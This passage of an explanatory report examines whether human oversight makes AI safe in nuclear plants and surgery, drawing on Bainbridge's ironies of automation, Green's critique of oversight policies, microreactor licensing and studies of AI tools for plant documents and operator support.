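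The value of the extra layer depends on how often the person misses an error that the AI has made:

*errors that get through = how often the AI is wrong × how often the person misses it when the AI is wrong*

Bye mentions AI engineers who talk about correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If an operator caught 90% of the AI's wrong answers, 6,000 of every million answers would still be wrong and get through. To reach one in a million, the operator could miss only one wrong answer in 60,000. The comparison is rough, since a wrong answer does not always cause a plant failure, but it suggests that a human check can make a fairly good AI adviser more useful without making it reliable enough to control a reactor.

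The calculation also depends on the person's judgement staying independent. If the AI's mistake is convincing, the operator may miss it far more often than they would miss an ordinary fault, and the regulators warn that people who trust a system completely stop being an effective backup. (How often people catch such mistakes in practice is a question for experiments.)

The argument shows that AI needs an independent check, but that check doesn't have to be a person. The regulators suggest that simpler, conventional systems could limit the damage from an AI failure, and these are easier to test than either an AI or a person. A person is the better choice when the decision depends on something the machine has no data about. *Evolving surgical teams* makes this point about surgeons, who generally have the best access to what is happening in an operation and the best understanding of it.

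### Someone who can answer for the decision

There could still be a case for keeping surgeons in command even if AI had better judgement. *Evolving surgical teams*, a paper whose first author is at King's College London, predicts that AI will "almost certainly" outperform surgeons at predicting outcomes during an operation, but still expects surgeons to keep making the decisions, partly because of accountability. If an AI made the decisions while people remained in the room, it would be unclear whether a person, the algorithm or the manufacturer was at fault for an error. The team might also be unsure who was in charge during an emergency.

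In a proposal co-written by Prokar Dasgupta and Sebastien Ourselin, the AI would offer the surgeon several options for the next step, each with a probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval. The surgeon would choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out, and the rest of the team would receive instructions based on that choice. In King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026), Dasgupta said that "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers" to preserve a clear chain of authority. Ourselin added that human oversight is also needed for patients' confidence.

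On carrying out tasks, though, the paper is closer to the weak claim, since it expects surgeons to delegate steps such as suturing to a robot, supervise it and intervene when necessary. It also acknowledges that a surgeon who acts as the sole decision-maker can cause a catastrophe by ignoring colleagues' concerns.

Lenworth Jacobs, a surgeon in Connecticut, is more concerned with trust. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026), he argues that patients need to know who or what is operating on them and who is accountable if something goes wrong. When he had major surgery himself, he found it reassuring to see his surgeon immediately before and after the operation and to ask questions during morning rounds. Jacobs wants standards and safeguards like those in aviation, but doesn't say that a surgeon must approve every act. His commentary appeared in the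 American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin* as his personal opinion, not the College's position.

People who live near a nuclear plant can't question its operators the way a patient can question a surgeon, so they depend on officials to ask questions for them. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) describes how this worked at Diablo Canyon in California. The state-appointed committee that reviews the plant's safety first learned from media reports that the owner had agreed to install an AI tool. After two fact-finding visits, the committee had no safety concerns. Little was at stake because the tool only searched documents, but a committee can't hold anyone accountable for a system it doesn't know about.

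Accountability, as distinct from legal liability, also requires some control over the outcome. If a surgeon signs off on a recommendation that nobody could have checked in time, the patient can blame the surgeon but is no better protected.

### Values and consent

Some surgical decisions depend on the patient's priorities, so technical knowledge alone can't settle them. In an operation for prostate cancer, removing more tissue can reduce the risk of leaving cancer behind but increase the risk of incontinence. An AI might estimate both risks accurately but have no information about how much the patient minds each one. The patient is under anaesthetic by the time the surgeon sees the tissue, so someone who has discussed the decision with them beforehand has to make it.

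Ehsan Jazini, a spinal surgeon who uses AI for measurements and planning, says in *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) that he explains to patients why he wants to use a robot and what the benefits and risks are, and then "it's their decision". This makes the surgeon a representative whose authority comes from the patient.

But if the decision belongs to the patient, the patient could presumably choose an autonomous robot. *Evolving surgical teams* proposes that patients should learn how far AI is involved in their operation before they consent. A patient might also state preferences in advance for the AI to follow. The consent argument therefore strongly supports a conversation before surgery, but it supports human command during the operation mainly when something comes up that the conversation didn't cover.

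Reactor operators make value judgements too, for example when they shut down a plant because of an ambiguous reading and accept the lost electricity. CNSC, ONR and NRC think developers should be able to verify that an algorithm puts safety first. They don't say how anyone would confirm that its decisions still put safety first once it is in use.

### How far the nuclear industry goes

The companies that sell AI to nuclear plants mostly keep it away from the controls. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, which made the AI tool used at Diablo Canyon, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". Diablo Canyon's owner called the tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". If a search with the tool fails, workers can search the way they did before. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry groups offered a similar assistant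 to plants across the US fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). A troubleshooting tool now in development would bring AI closer to decisions about equipment.

More than 65 reactors use software from Nuclearn, which sells AI that drafts engineering evaluations and sorts reports of plant problems. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent says in Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* that engineers must be able to see the reasoning and adjust the output before signing it off. He also says the software can automate a job that used to take a team. In Appleyard's *Working smarter in nuclear* (2025), he promises that users are "always in control" and that the AI "doesn't hallucinate". A user who believes the AI doesn't hallucinate has less reason to check its output. Nuclearn also has a commercial reason for caution, since a document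 tool faces far less regulation than a reactor controller.

Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory wants humans in the loop wherever a decision could have serious consequences, but he thinks AI could eventually act as a direct control, like the brakes in a car (Reuters Events, *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*).

Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy showed a slide at an international symposium that put human intervention in future AI-run plants at under 5% during normal operations, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called this a move away from humans in the loop. Such a plant would conflict with the strong claim if the other 95% included consequential acts, but it would be compatible with the weak claim, because an operator who rarely intervenes may still be able to. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the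 talk, worried that people would lose the know-how to intervene.

Bye shares that worry, though he is one of the clearest advocates of a human role. He concludes that AI "cannot be let loose" on safety systems or plant control without human oversight and control, but he expects operators to do less by hand and spend more time monitoring and reviewing. He therefore wants designers to plan the operator's role from the first day of a project rather than add it at the end. He also raises what he calls a wild idea, an AI that deliberately mixes good and bad advice so that operators have to keep thinking.

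## The case that a human check is a weak safeguard

Bye expects operators to spend more of their time monitoring, a job that critics of human oversight think people do badly. In their view, a plant or hospital can put a qualified person in the right place, with the authority to intervene, and still gain little protection, because working alongside the machine makes that person less able to help.

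### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of this argument, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates modern AI. It examined industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person has to take over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge found it ironic that the more advanced the control system is, the more the plant may depend on its operator.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may consider operators unreliable and try to replace them with automation. But designers make errors too, and these are a major source of operating problems. Designers also can't automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These usually include checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

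Taking over requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice again, yet has to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions.

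Operators' knowledge also fades when they don't use it often. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills.

The operator may also not know the plant's current state. Under manual control, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. Engineers now call this loss of awareness and readiness the out-of-the-loop problem.

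Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

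The owner installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer considers more factors and works faster, the operator cannot follow it in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should override the computer's.

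Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and parts of it apply to reactors and surgery better than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens, whereas a surgeon watching a robot mill bone has something to follow throughout. The last step of the argument depends on engineers being able to fully specify the computer's decisions, as they can with conventional automation. An AI that has learned its behaviour from data is even harder to monitor, because there are no written rules to check it against.

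### Green's argument against oversight policies

Bainbridge was writing for engineers. Ben Green, now a professor at the University of Michigan, makes a related argument about policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs roughly as follows:

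1. These policies treat human oversight as a protection against the harm that algorithms can do.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore leave an algorithm's flaws in place while making its use look acceptable. They also help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.
4. So human oversight should not be the central way of regulating government algorithms.

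The third step implies that an ineffective human check could be worse than none, if the agency would otherwise have had to defend the algorithm on its own merits.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any form of human oversight it proposes. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. A nuclear version might require a plant's owner to test in a simulator whether crews catch an AI's wrong diagnoses before counting them as a safeguard.

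Green's argument does not automatically apply to reactors or surgery. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. A surgeon has one patient on the table and years of training, so the claim about many cases needs separate evidence in surgery.

The nuclear industry already does some of what Green asks for. Han and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants*, build on an NRC review process that covers staffing, training and tests of how well people work with the finished system. They don't think this process fully deals with AI yet, partly because an AI's performance may change after the tests.

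In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues compare careless use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it implies safety without explaining what the person does. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose AI. A narrow tool leaves the person the separate job of deciding whether its output makes sense in the wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the person's analysis, so checking it properly requires the time and expertise it was supposed to save.

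By this reasoning, human oversight should work better for software that highlights a bile duct than for an assistant that diagnoses a plant fault and recommends a response. But the objection applies mainly when plant owners want to save labour, since a full crew can still do its own analysis.

Speed and volume also weaken human checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval becomes rubber-stamping when people have too much to approve, and that nobody can approve every action an AI agent takes during a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls having a human in the loop "often impractical", but its example of excessive speed is a chat application with millions of users, which has little in common with a single surgical operation.

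### The cautious conclusion

One response to the weakness of human checks is to reject any system that is acceptably safe only because a person is checking it. Bainbridge took this position on failures that develop within seconds, as some do in a pressurised water reactor. She wrote that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and that engineers shouldn't build it if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

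*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which uses military intervention as its example, similarly proposes that organisations first limit where, when and how they use AI in safety-critical decisions, and only then add a well-prepared human in the loop. According to the paper, this safeguard "ceases to be useful" if that person is likely to treat the AI's suggestion as unchallengeable.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, are most concerned about handovers of control between machine and person. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod was incomplete, and the reactor's power rose too far within about 40 seconds. They list many ways a handover to or from an AI could fail. For example, the AI might ask for help too late, or the operator might take control without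 understanding the state of the plant or hand control to an AI that is already showing signs of a fault.

Mascherona and colleagues rule out full autonomy and conclude that automation should "augment" human judgement. Their position is milder than Bainbridge's, since they would accept an AI controlling the reactor under supervision if the owner could show that the risk of a bad handover was acceptably low. They also assume that AI is suitable for the job in principle.

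Experts have also urged caution in surgery, including in two commentaries published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*. Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, want safeguards that let surgeons keep developing the judgement they need to oversee autonomous systems. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University wants models of the individual patient to be used to keep a robot's actions within protective boundaries. Taylor's idea addresses Bainbridge's concern more directly, because a boundary around an artery could protect the patient even if the surgeon's attention wanders.

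### The case for more autonomy

The same premises can also support removing the human check. A supervisor who can veto the machine's decisions will sometimes stop it when it is right, so a fair comparison has to count the errors that the supervisor adds:

*errors with a veto = machine errors the person misses + correct decisions the person wrongly overrides*

A human veto that reduces errors when a machine is mediocre can increase them when the machine is excellent. Suppose a machine gets 1 decision in 1,000 wrong and the supervisor catches half of these errors. The veto then prevents one error in every 2,000 decisions, so it causes more errors than it prevents if the supervisor also wrongly overrides more than about 1 in 2,000 of the correct decisions. If the machine instead got 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the same supervisor could wrongly override about 1 correct decision in 38 before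 the veto caused more errors than it prevented.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison treats all errors as equally bad. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly costs money, whereas a missed fault could damage the core. A plant might therefore sensibly keep a veto even if it adds many harmless errors. But at Three Mile Island, the wrongful override was the dangerous error. Green also accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse.

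In the nuclear industry, the main advocates of more autonomy are designers of microreactors, which are sized to power a remote community or a military base. They generally give a different reason. In *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Ramuhalli and Cetiner cite "a need to reduce operational staffing levels" to make these reactors economically viable.

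US regulators have moved in the same direction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule known as Part 57, would create a faster route to a licence. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the rule would make remote and autonomous operation possible and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the designs "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored". Many of them rely on gravity and natural convection, and need little or no operator action when something goes wrong.

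To qualify under the proposed rule, a microreactor design would have to limit the radiation dose at the site boundary to 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in an accident and hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The rationale, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, is that licensing such reactors like large plants may add cost and delay without a matching gain in safety.

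The argument is that an accident would do little harm and that the reactor can cool itself. It doesn't show that an AI runs a reactor better than an operator does. If the argument is right, these reactors could satisfy the cautious position too, because their safety wouldn't depend on a human check. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), attorneys general from nine states and the District of Columbia doubt that the evidence is good enough. They call many of the designs "largely untested and experimental" and want the NRC to apply more conservative standards until it knows more.

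An experiment at Purdue University also relied on a safeguard other than a watchful operator. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team adjusted the power of a small research reactor remotely and automatically, then added a model trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

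In surgery, the argument is more about performance. Axel Krieger, who develops autonomous robots at Johns Hopkins, told Science Friday that cutting a tumour precisely out of healthy tissue is "so difficult for surgeons". Asked whether a robot could do some things better, he replied, "that's what we are working on." He told Medical Design Briefs about a robot that completed eight consecutive clipping-and-cutting steps of gallbladder removal without intervention.

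The robot operated on animal organs outside the body, as *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports, although Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* refers to a "lifelike patient". Krieger also designed the robot to announce its next action, such as placing a clip on an artery, so that the surgeon knows what is coming. His work is a good reason to pursue autonomy on specific tasks, but the case against a surgeon's veto needs a comparison between the robot alone and the robot with a surgeon who can stop it.

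### Can better design fix the problem?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are arguments against doing oversight badly. Bainbridge devoted much of her paper to remedies. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. But she opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Bye's "wild idea" of mixing good and bad advice faces the same objection.

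The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* is also optimistic about design. It describes operators who stay aware of a plant, even when far from the equipment, through well-designed displays and automation whose behaviour they can see. Han and Kim expect AI to reduce direct operating errors but increase cognitive ones, such as automation bias. They recommend clear handovers and periodic retraining.

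*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations test a reviewer's actual power, for example by setting a minimum time for reviewing safety-critical decisions and giving the reviewer access to the primary evidence. These tests would expose what the paper calls "fictional human oversight", but a reviewer could have enough time and evidence and still make the wrong decision.

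Giving operators more rules won't necessarily help. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without that variation. Bainbridge similarly found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

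Practice and better alarms may reduce the loss of skill and attention, but the "impossible task" is harder to eliminate through design. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide at a speed and by methods that the operator can follow. This might sacrifice some of the performance that justified installing the computer. Green considers it an open empirical question whether better forms of oversight would work. The answer probably depends on how much time people have, since Bainbridge thought they could be impressive problem solvers but were less effective under time pressure.

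## Does AI reduce errors in nuclear plants?

No study seems to show that AI has reduced the number of safety events at operating nuclear plants. Plants are adopting AI quickly, but mostly to handle documents, and the companies and agencies involved report how much time it saves rather than how many errors it prevents. The tools most likely to stop operator mistakes in the control room are still largely research projects.

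### What plants use now

In October 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year, and that most had accepted. Its article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), says the tools were used for documents first because paperwork is a plant's main output apart from electricity. Staff have to record how they respond to everything from a cracked sidewalk to a reactor fault.

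The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), a document assistant that Atomic Canyon and three industry groups launched in August. Plants had piloted two of its functions over the previous six months, according to Atomic Canyon (2026). The first function answers questions in plain language and cites the records behind each answer. The second searches reports of past problems across the industry by meaning instead of keywords, so an engineer who types "binding valve" might find a report about a valve that "stuck". This could prevent an error if another plant has already had the same problem, but if the search finds nothing, an engineer might take that as evidence that no other plant has had it.

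Diablo Canyon uses Atomic Canyon's earlier product, Neutron, which searches a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). A wrong answer from Neutron probably matters more, since staff may act on it the same day.

IEEE Spectrum's article counts NuScale Power, a company working on small reactors, among Nuclearn's more than 65 US partners, so not all of the partners are existing plants.

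The language models from both companies aren't used to control plants, but IEEE Spectrum's statement that they "don't go anywhere near power plant operations" is less accurate for decisions about equipment. In July, Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with maintenance records and operators' logs to help engineers decide whether an alarm is a nuisance or a real problem. Several plants already use it. If the software wrongly attributes a worn pump's vibration to a faulty sensor, and the engineer agrees, the pump stays in service. Nuclearn reports "significant improvements in alarm response time and diagnosis speed" but gives no figures and doesn't claim that the diagnoses are correct more often.

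Software from Blue Wave AI Labs also goes beyond paperwork by forecasting thermal limits, which restrict how much power a boiling water reactor can draw from its fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave Blue Wave and two plant owners an award for the software, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025). Better forecasts should help engineers plan reactor operation with enough margin, but an award for accuracy doesn't show whether the software has prevented errors.

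### A licence chapter in one day

Developers also use AI to apply for permission to build reactors. In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy (DOE), a tool from the company Everstar rewrote an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor in the form of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence application. It produced 208 pages in one day, whereas a team typically needs four to six weeks, according to the DOE. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) specifies that the result was only chapter 5 of an application, although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes it as a licence application.

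An expert who reviewed the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of a document, which usually changes after others comment on it. For example, the DOE's laboratory in Idaho issued Revision 0 of a proposed method for evaluating a similar Microsoft tool in September 2025. Six months later, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) revised every part of the method to incorporate comments.

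The expert's verdict is therefore moderately encouraging, but it doesn't include an error count or a comparison with a human-written chapter. The tool's task was also easier than one would expect from the page count, because people had already analysed the reactor's safety. The demonstration tested whether AI can convert an analysis from one format to another, not whether it can produce one.

The NRC also uses AI in its own licensing reviews, and its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that this is shortening them (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, wants to judge AI by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster. She added that this must not compromise the quality or independence of the NRC's decisions, according to FedScoop's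 *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Time saved is easy to measure, but a drop in quality could take years to show up.

### Paperwork as safety work

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that people who promote using AI to draft licensing documents mistakenly treat producing the documents as the goal. Licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Writing the safety analysis helps them do this, because engineers have to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is, and which design would handle it best.

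Suppose an engineer has to explain why two backup pumps cannot fail together. While tracing the pipes, the engineer might discover that both pumps use the same cooling water supply. If a language model wrote the explanation instead, it could produce a fluent paragraph stating that the pumps are independent, because earlier applications contain many such paragraphs, and the shared supply would remain a latent error.

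Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that reviewers would catch errors in AI-written text, because the errors would be subtle, the text would be convincing, and people tend to trust a machine's output even when they have expertise of their own. They expect a review careful enough to overcome this tendency would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and a NASA literature review that found no evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. The NASA researchers warned that automating these arguments changes the human's job in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

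Some of this evidence is out of date. The study of programmers used tools from early 2025, and the accuracy figures that Guerra and Khlaaf cite include a test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions. Current models are far better. But the argument about understanding doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. Even if an AI wrote a flawless analysis, the plant owner's engineers might not know why the plant is safe.

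That argument is most convincing when AI does the original analysis, less convincing for a format conversion like the DOE's, and least convincing when AI checks work that people have done. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, uses AI partly for such checks. *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026) quotes its founder, Bill Gates, as saying that the company uses AI "to check our plans, check our designs". The engineers still have to produce the design, and the AI might find something they missed.

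The industry's main reply is that experts review everything. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets him 70% to 90% of the way, "but you, as the expert, really have to examine it." He also thinks spending less time on drafting leaves more time for developing and testing safety measures. Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming plans to restrict her team's AI to linking established computer models, moving data between them and catching common errors. FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, told a symposium that "we're always validating, always looking at the outputs."

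Harter and Buggs describe what experts are supposed to do, but neither reports how many errors the experts find or miss. De Sousa Oliveira's answer is stronger in one respect, because it limits what the AI can get wrong.

Careful review would also reduce the time saved. An expert who checks 10 pages a day would need about 21 working days, or just over four weeks, to check 208 pages. The team took about as long to write the chapter, but the review takes less labour because only one person does it. A chapter written by people also needs review, so the comparison is a little unfair to AI. Guerra and Khlaaf may therefore be wrong that AI would increase the total work. But a company that wants most of the advertised time savings has a reason to check less carefully.

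The NRC also has fewer experienced people to do its own checking. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior staff and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more full-time positions. It also describes a new rule that lets applicants reuse safety analyses from DOE and military reactor projects, the kind of material Everstar's tool converts. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. If applicants can draft faster while the NRC loses reviewers, it becomes harder to keep the promise that an expert examines every page.

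### From an alarm to an action

None of these tools would help a reactor operator much in the first minutes of a fault. Software for that purpose has to follow the operator's work from alarm to action. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) divides this work into four stages, using a method the NRC developed for analysing human error.

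| Stage | What an operator might get wrong | What the software could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Missing a critical alarm among many, or believing a faulty sensor | A check on whether the readings are valid and meet the conditions for starting a procedure |
| Working out the cause | Confusing one fault with another | A diagnosis and the reasons for it |
| Planning the response | Misjudging how much time is left | The time until an automatic shutdown, and a forecast of key readings |
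| Carrying it out | Skipping a step or operating the wrong control | Support for the actions in the procedure |

Suppose the measured water level in a steam generator starts to fall. The cause could be a leak, a failing pump or a broken level sensor. The software first compares the sensor's reading with related readings to check whether it is believable. It then lists the possible faults with a confidence level for each, perhaps 70% for the pump and 20% for a leak, and shows which readings led to that ranking. The operator can then check a trend graph to see whether the flow from the pump dropped just before the water level did.

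The software then compares the readings with the entry conditions of the procedure for a failing pump. It also estimates how long the crew has before the reactor protection system shuts the reactor down. The operator decides whether to start the procedure. In Cho and Lee's design, a yellow panel shows the top diagnosis and the number of the matching procedure. The operator can select the diagnosis to see the alternatives.

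Cho and Lee leave the last two stages to separate software. In the final stage, a program could compare the control an operator selects with the current step of the procedure and ask for confirmation if they don't match. This would be an electronic form of peer checking, and it would be just as weak against mistakes. If the software has diagnosed the wrong fault and the operator has accepted its diagnosis, the program will check each action against the wrong procedure and detect no error. To avoid this, the program would need some independent evidence about the state of the plant.

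### Tests of operator support

Researchers often test the diagnosis step alone. They generate faults on a simulator, train a model on some of the data and measure how often it identifies the right fault. Cho and Lee write that such studies generally report high accuracy on a predefined set of events. They add that the models might do worse in a plant because real data differ from simulated data, a broken instrument can give the model wrong readings, and the model may behave unpredictably when a fault is unlike any in its training.

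These problems can matter more than a model's reported accuracy. A model that correctly diagnoses 99% of familiar faults but no unfamiliar ones would be only about 89% accurate if 10% of real faults were unfamiliar. Most of its errors would occur in the unusual events where operators most need help.

False alerts are another problem for software that looks for faults before an alarm sounds. Software that checks the plant once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 1 of every 10,000 checks would produce about 53 false alerts a year. If the plant had five real faults a year and the software detected all of them, fewer than one alert in ten would be genuine, and a crew might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

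*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system of the same name, built at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The system runs on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a high-temperature gas-cooled demonstration reactor. A model trained on sequences of data diagnoses the initial fault from 33 plant measurements. A second component links the written emergency procedure to the controls on the operator's screens. A third simulates the operator's thinking to predict how long a task will take and where the operator might get confused. A fourth uses a language model to estimate the probability of human error. The last component, called a safety gate, combines the predicted mental load with the estimated risk. If the risk is above a set threshold, the system can only make a suggestion, which a person has to approve.

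Xiao, Tong and colleagues report that on the simulator, NuHF-Claw could anticipate when the interface would overload an operator and restrict unsafe recommendations. These abilities are useful, but the results do not show that licensed crews make fewer errors with the system than without it. The human error probabilities are estimates from a model rather than counts of errors.

The claim that automatic diagnosis "eliminates human errors associated with manual fault diagnosis" is too strong, because the model can make diagnostic errors of its own. When the estimated risk is high, the safety gate requires the operator's approval, which could be safer than letting the software act on its own. But the estimate can be high because the operator seems likely to make an error, and that same operator must then check the software.

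Other projects are at a similar stage. AROMA-GPT, from Texas A&M University, advises operators using a digital twin, a virtual copy of a reactor that updates in real time. Its developer, Zavier Ndum Ndum, chose this approach partly because many of the advanced reactors he has in mind don't exist yet. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes what the tool could do for operators but doesn't describe a trial with them. Cho and Lee's paper covers only the design and construction of the interface.

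An accurate AI adviser can fail to improve a crew's decisions, so testing the algorithm alone does not show whether it reduces the crew's errors. The crew may already know the answer, disbelieve the software, or spend too long examining its reasons. A convincing study would give licensed crews the same kinds of faults with and without the AI, and record wrong diagnoses, wrong actions and time taken. It would also include some scenarios in which the AI gives wrong advice.

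Such a study would have to be large, because trained crews don't make many errors. Suppose crews choose the wrong procedure in 10% of scenarios without AI and 5% with it. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need roughly 430 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If every crew did five runs with the AI and five without, that would take 86 crews. Harder scenarios would reduce the number of runs needed. If the error rates were 40% and 20%, about 80 runs under each condition would be enough, or 16 crews. But the result would then apply to unusually difficult faults rather than routine operation.

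Plants already use simulators for training, and these could also be used to test whether AI reduces errors. In August, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes such simulators, announced that they would work together (Nuclearn, 2026). Their plans include "AI-assisted operator decision support" and AI tools that help instructors write scenarios and summarise trainees' performance. They could test the decision support on these simulators before selling it to plants.

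### What happened when control rooms went digital

Nuclear plants went through a related change when they replaced panels of switches and dials with computer screens. Xiao, Tong and colleagues write that studies found a reduction in human-error incidents, "from 49% to 41%", but they don't cite a source or say what these are percentages of. The figures also concern computer screens, so they are not evidence about AI.

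These figures seem most likely to be shares of all incidents, and if so, they have the same weakness as the error shares discussed earlier. Suppose an older control room has 100 incidents, 49 caused by people and 51 by equipment. If equipment incidents stay at 51 after the change and the human share falls to 41%, people now cause about 35 incidents, a reduction of more than a quarter. But the human share would also be 41% if people still caused 49 incidents and less reliable new equipment caused about 71, so the figures don't show whether human performance improved greatly or not at all.

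The evidence that screens bring new kinds of error is easier to interpret. On a conventional panel, each switch has a fixed place. With *soft control*, operators have to find the right display, open it and select the equipment before they can do anything. Xiao, Tong and colleagues, citing research from 2000 and 2011, write that soft control has introduced new errors, mostly cognitive. An operator can get lost among the displays, or think that a controller is in one mode when it is in another (mode confusion). Moving between screens also adds to the crew's mental load while they are trying to understand a fault.

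An operator may now be less likely to grab the neighbouring switch and more likely to act on the wrong display. Peer checking may also be harder, because a colleague across the room can see a hand moving towards a switch but may not be able to read a small window on someone else's screen.

AI advice could add to this problem, because it gives operators something else to open and read. Cho and Lee try to limit the burden by putting the main diagnosis at the top and the details underneath, so that operators can examine the evidence without leaving the screen. This seems sensible, but whether it leaves a busy crew better off is something that only a test with operators can establish. (How more automation affects an operator's awareness and readiness to take over is a separate question.)

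### Why fewer events would be hard to prove

There seem to be no measurements from operating plants of how many errors AI prevents or how many failures it adds. This lack of data isn't evidence that AI doesn't work, because NIVA has been available to the whole fleet only since August, and a document search might prevent a latent error that wouldn't have caused trouble for ten years.

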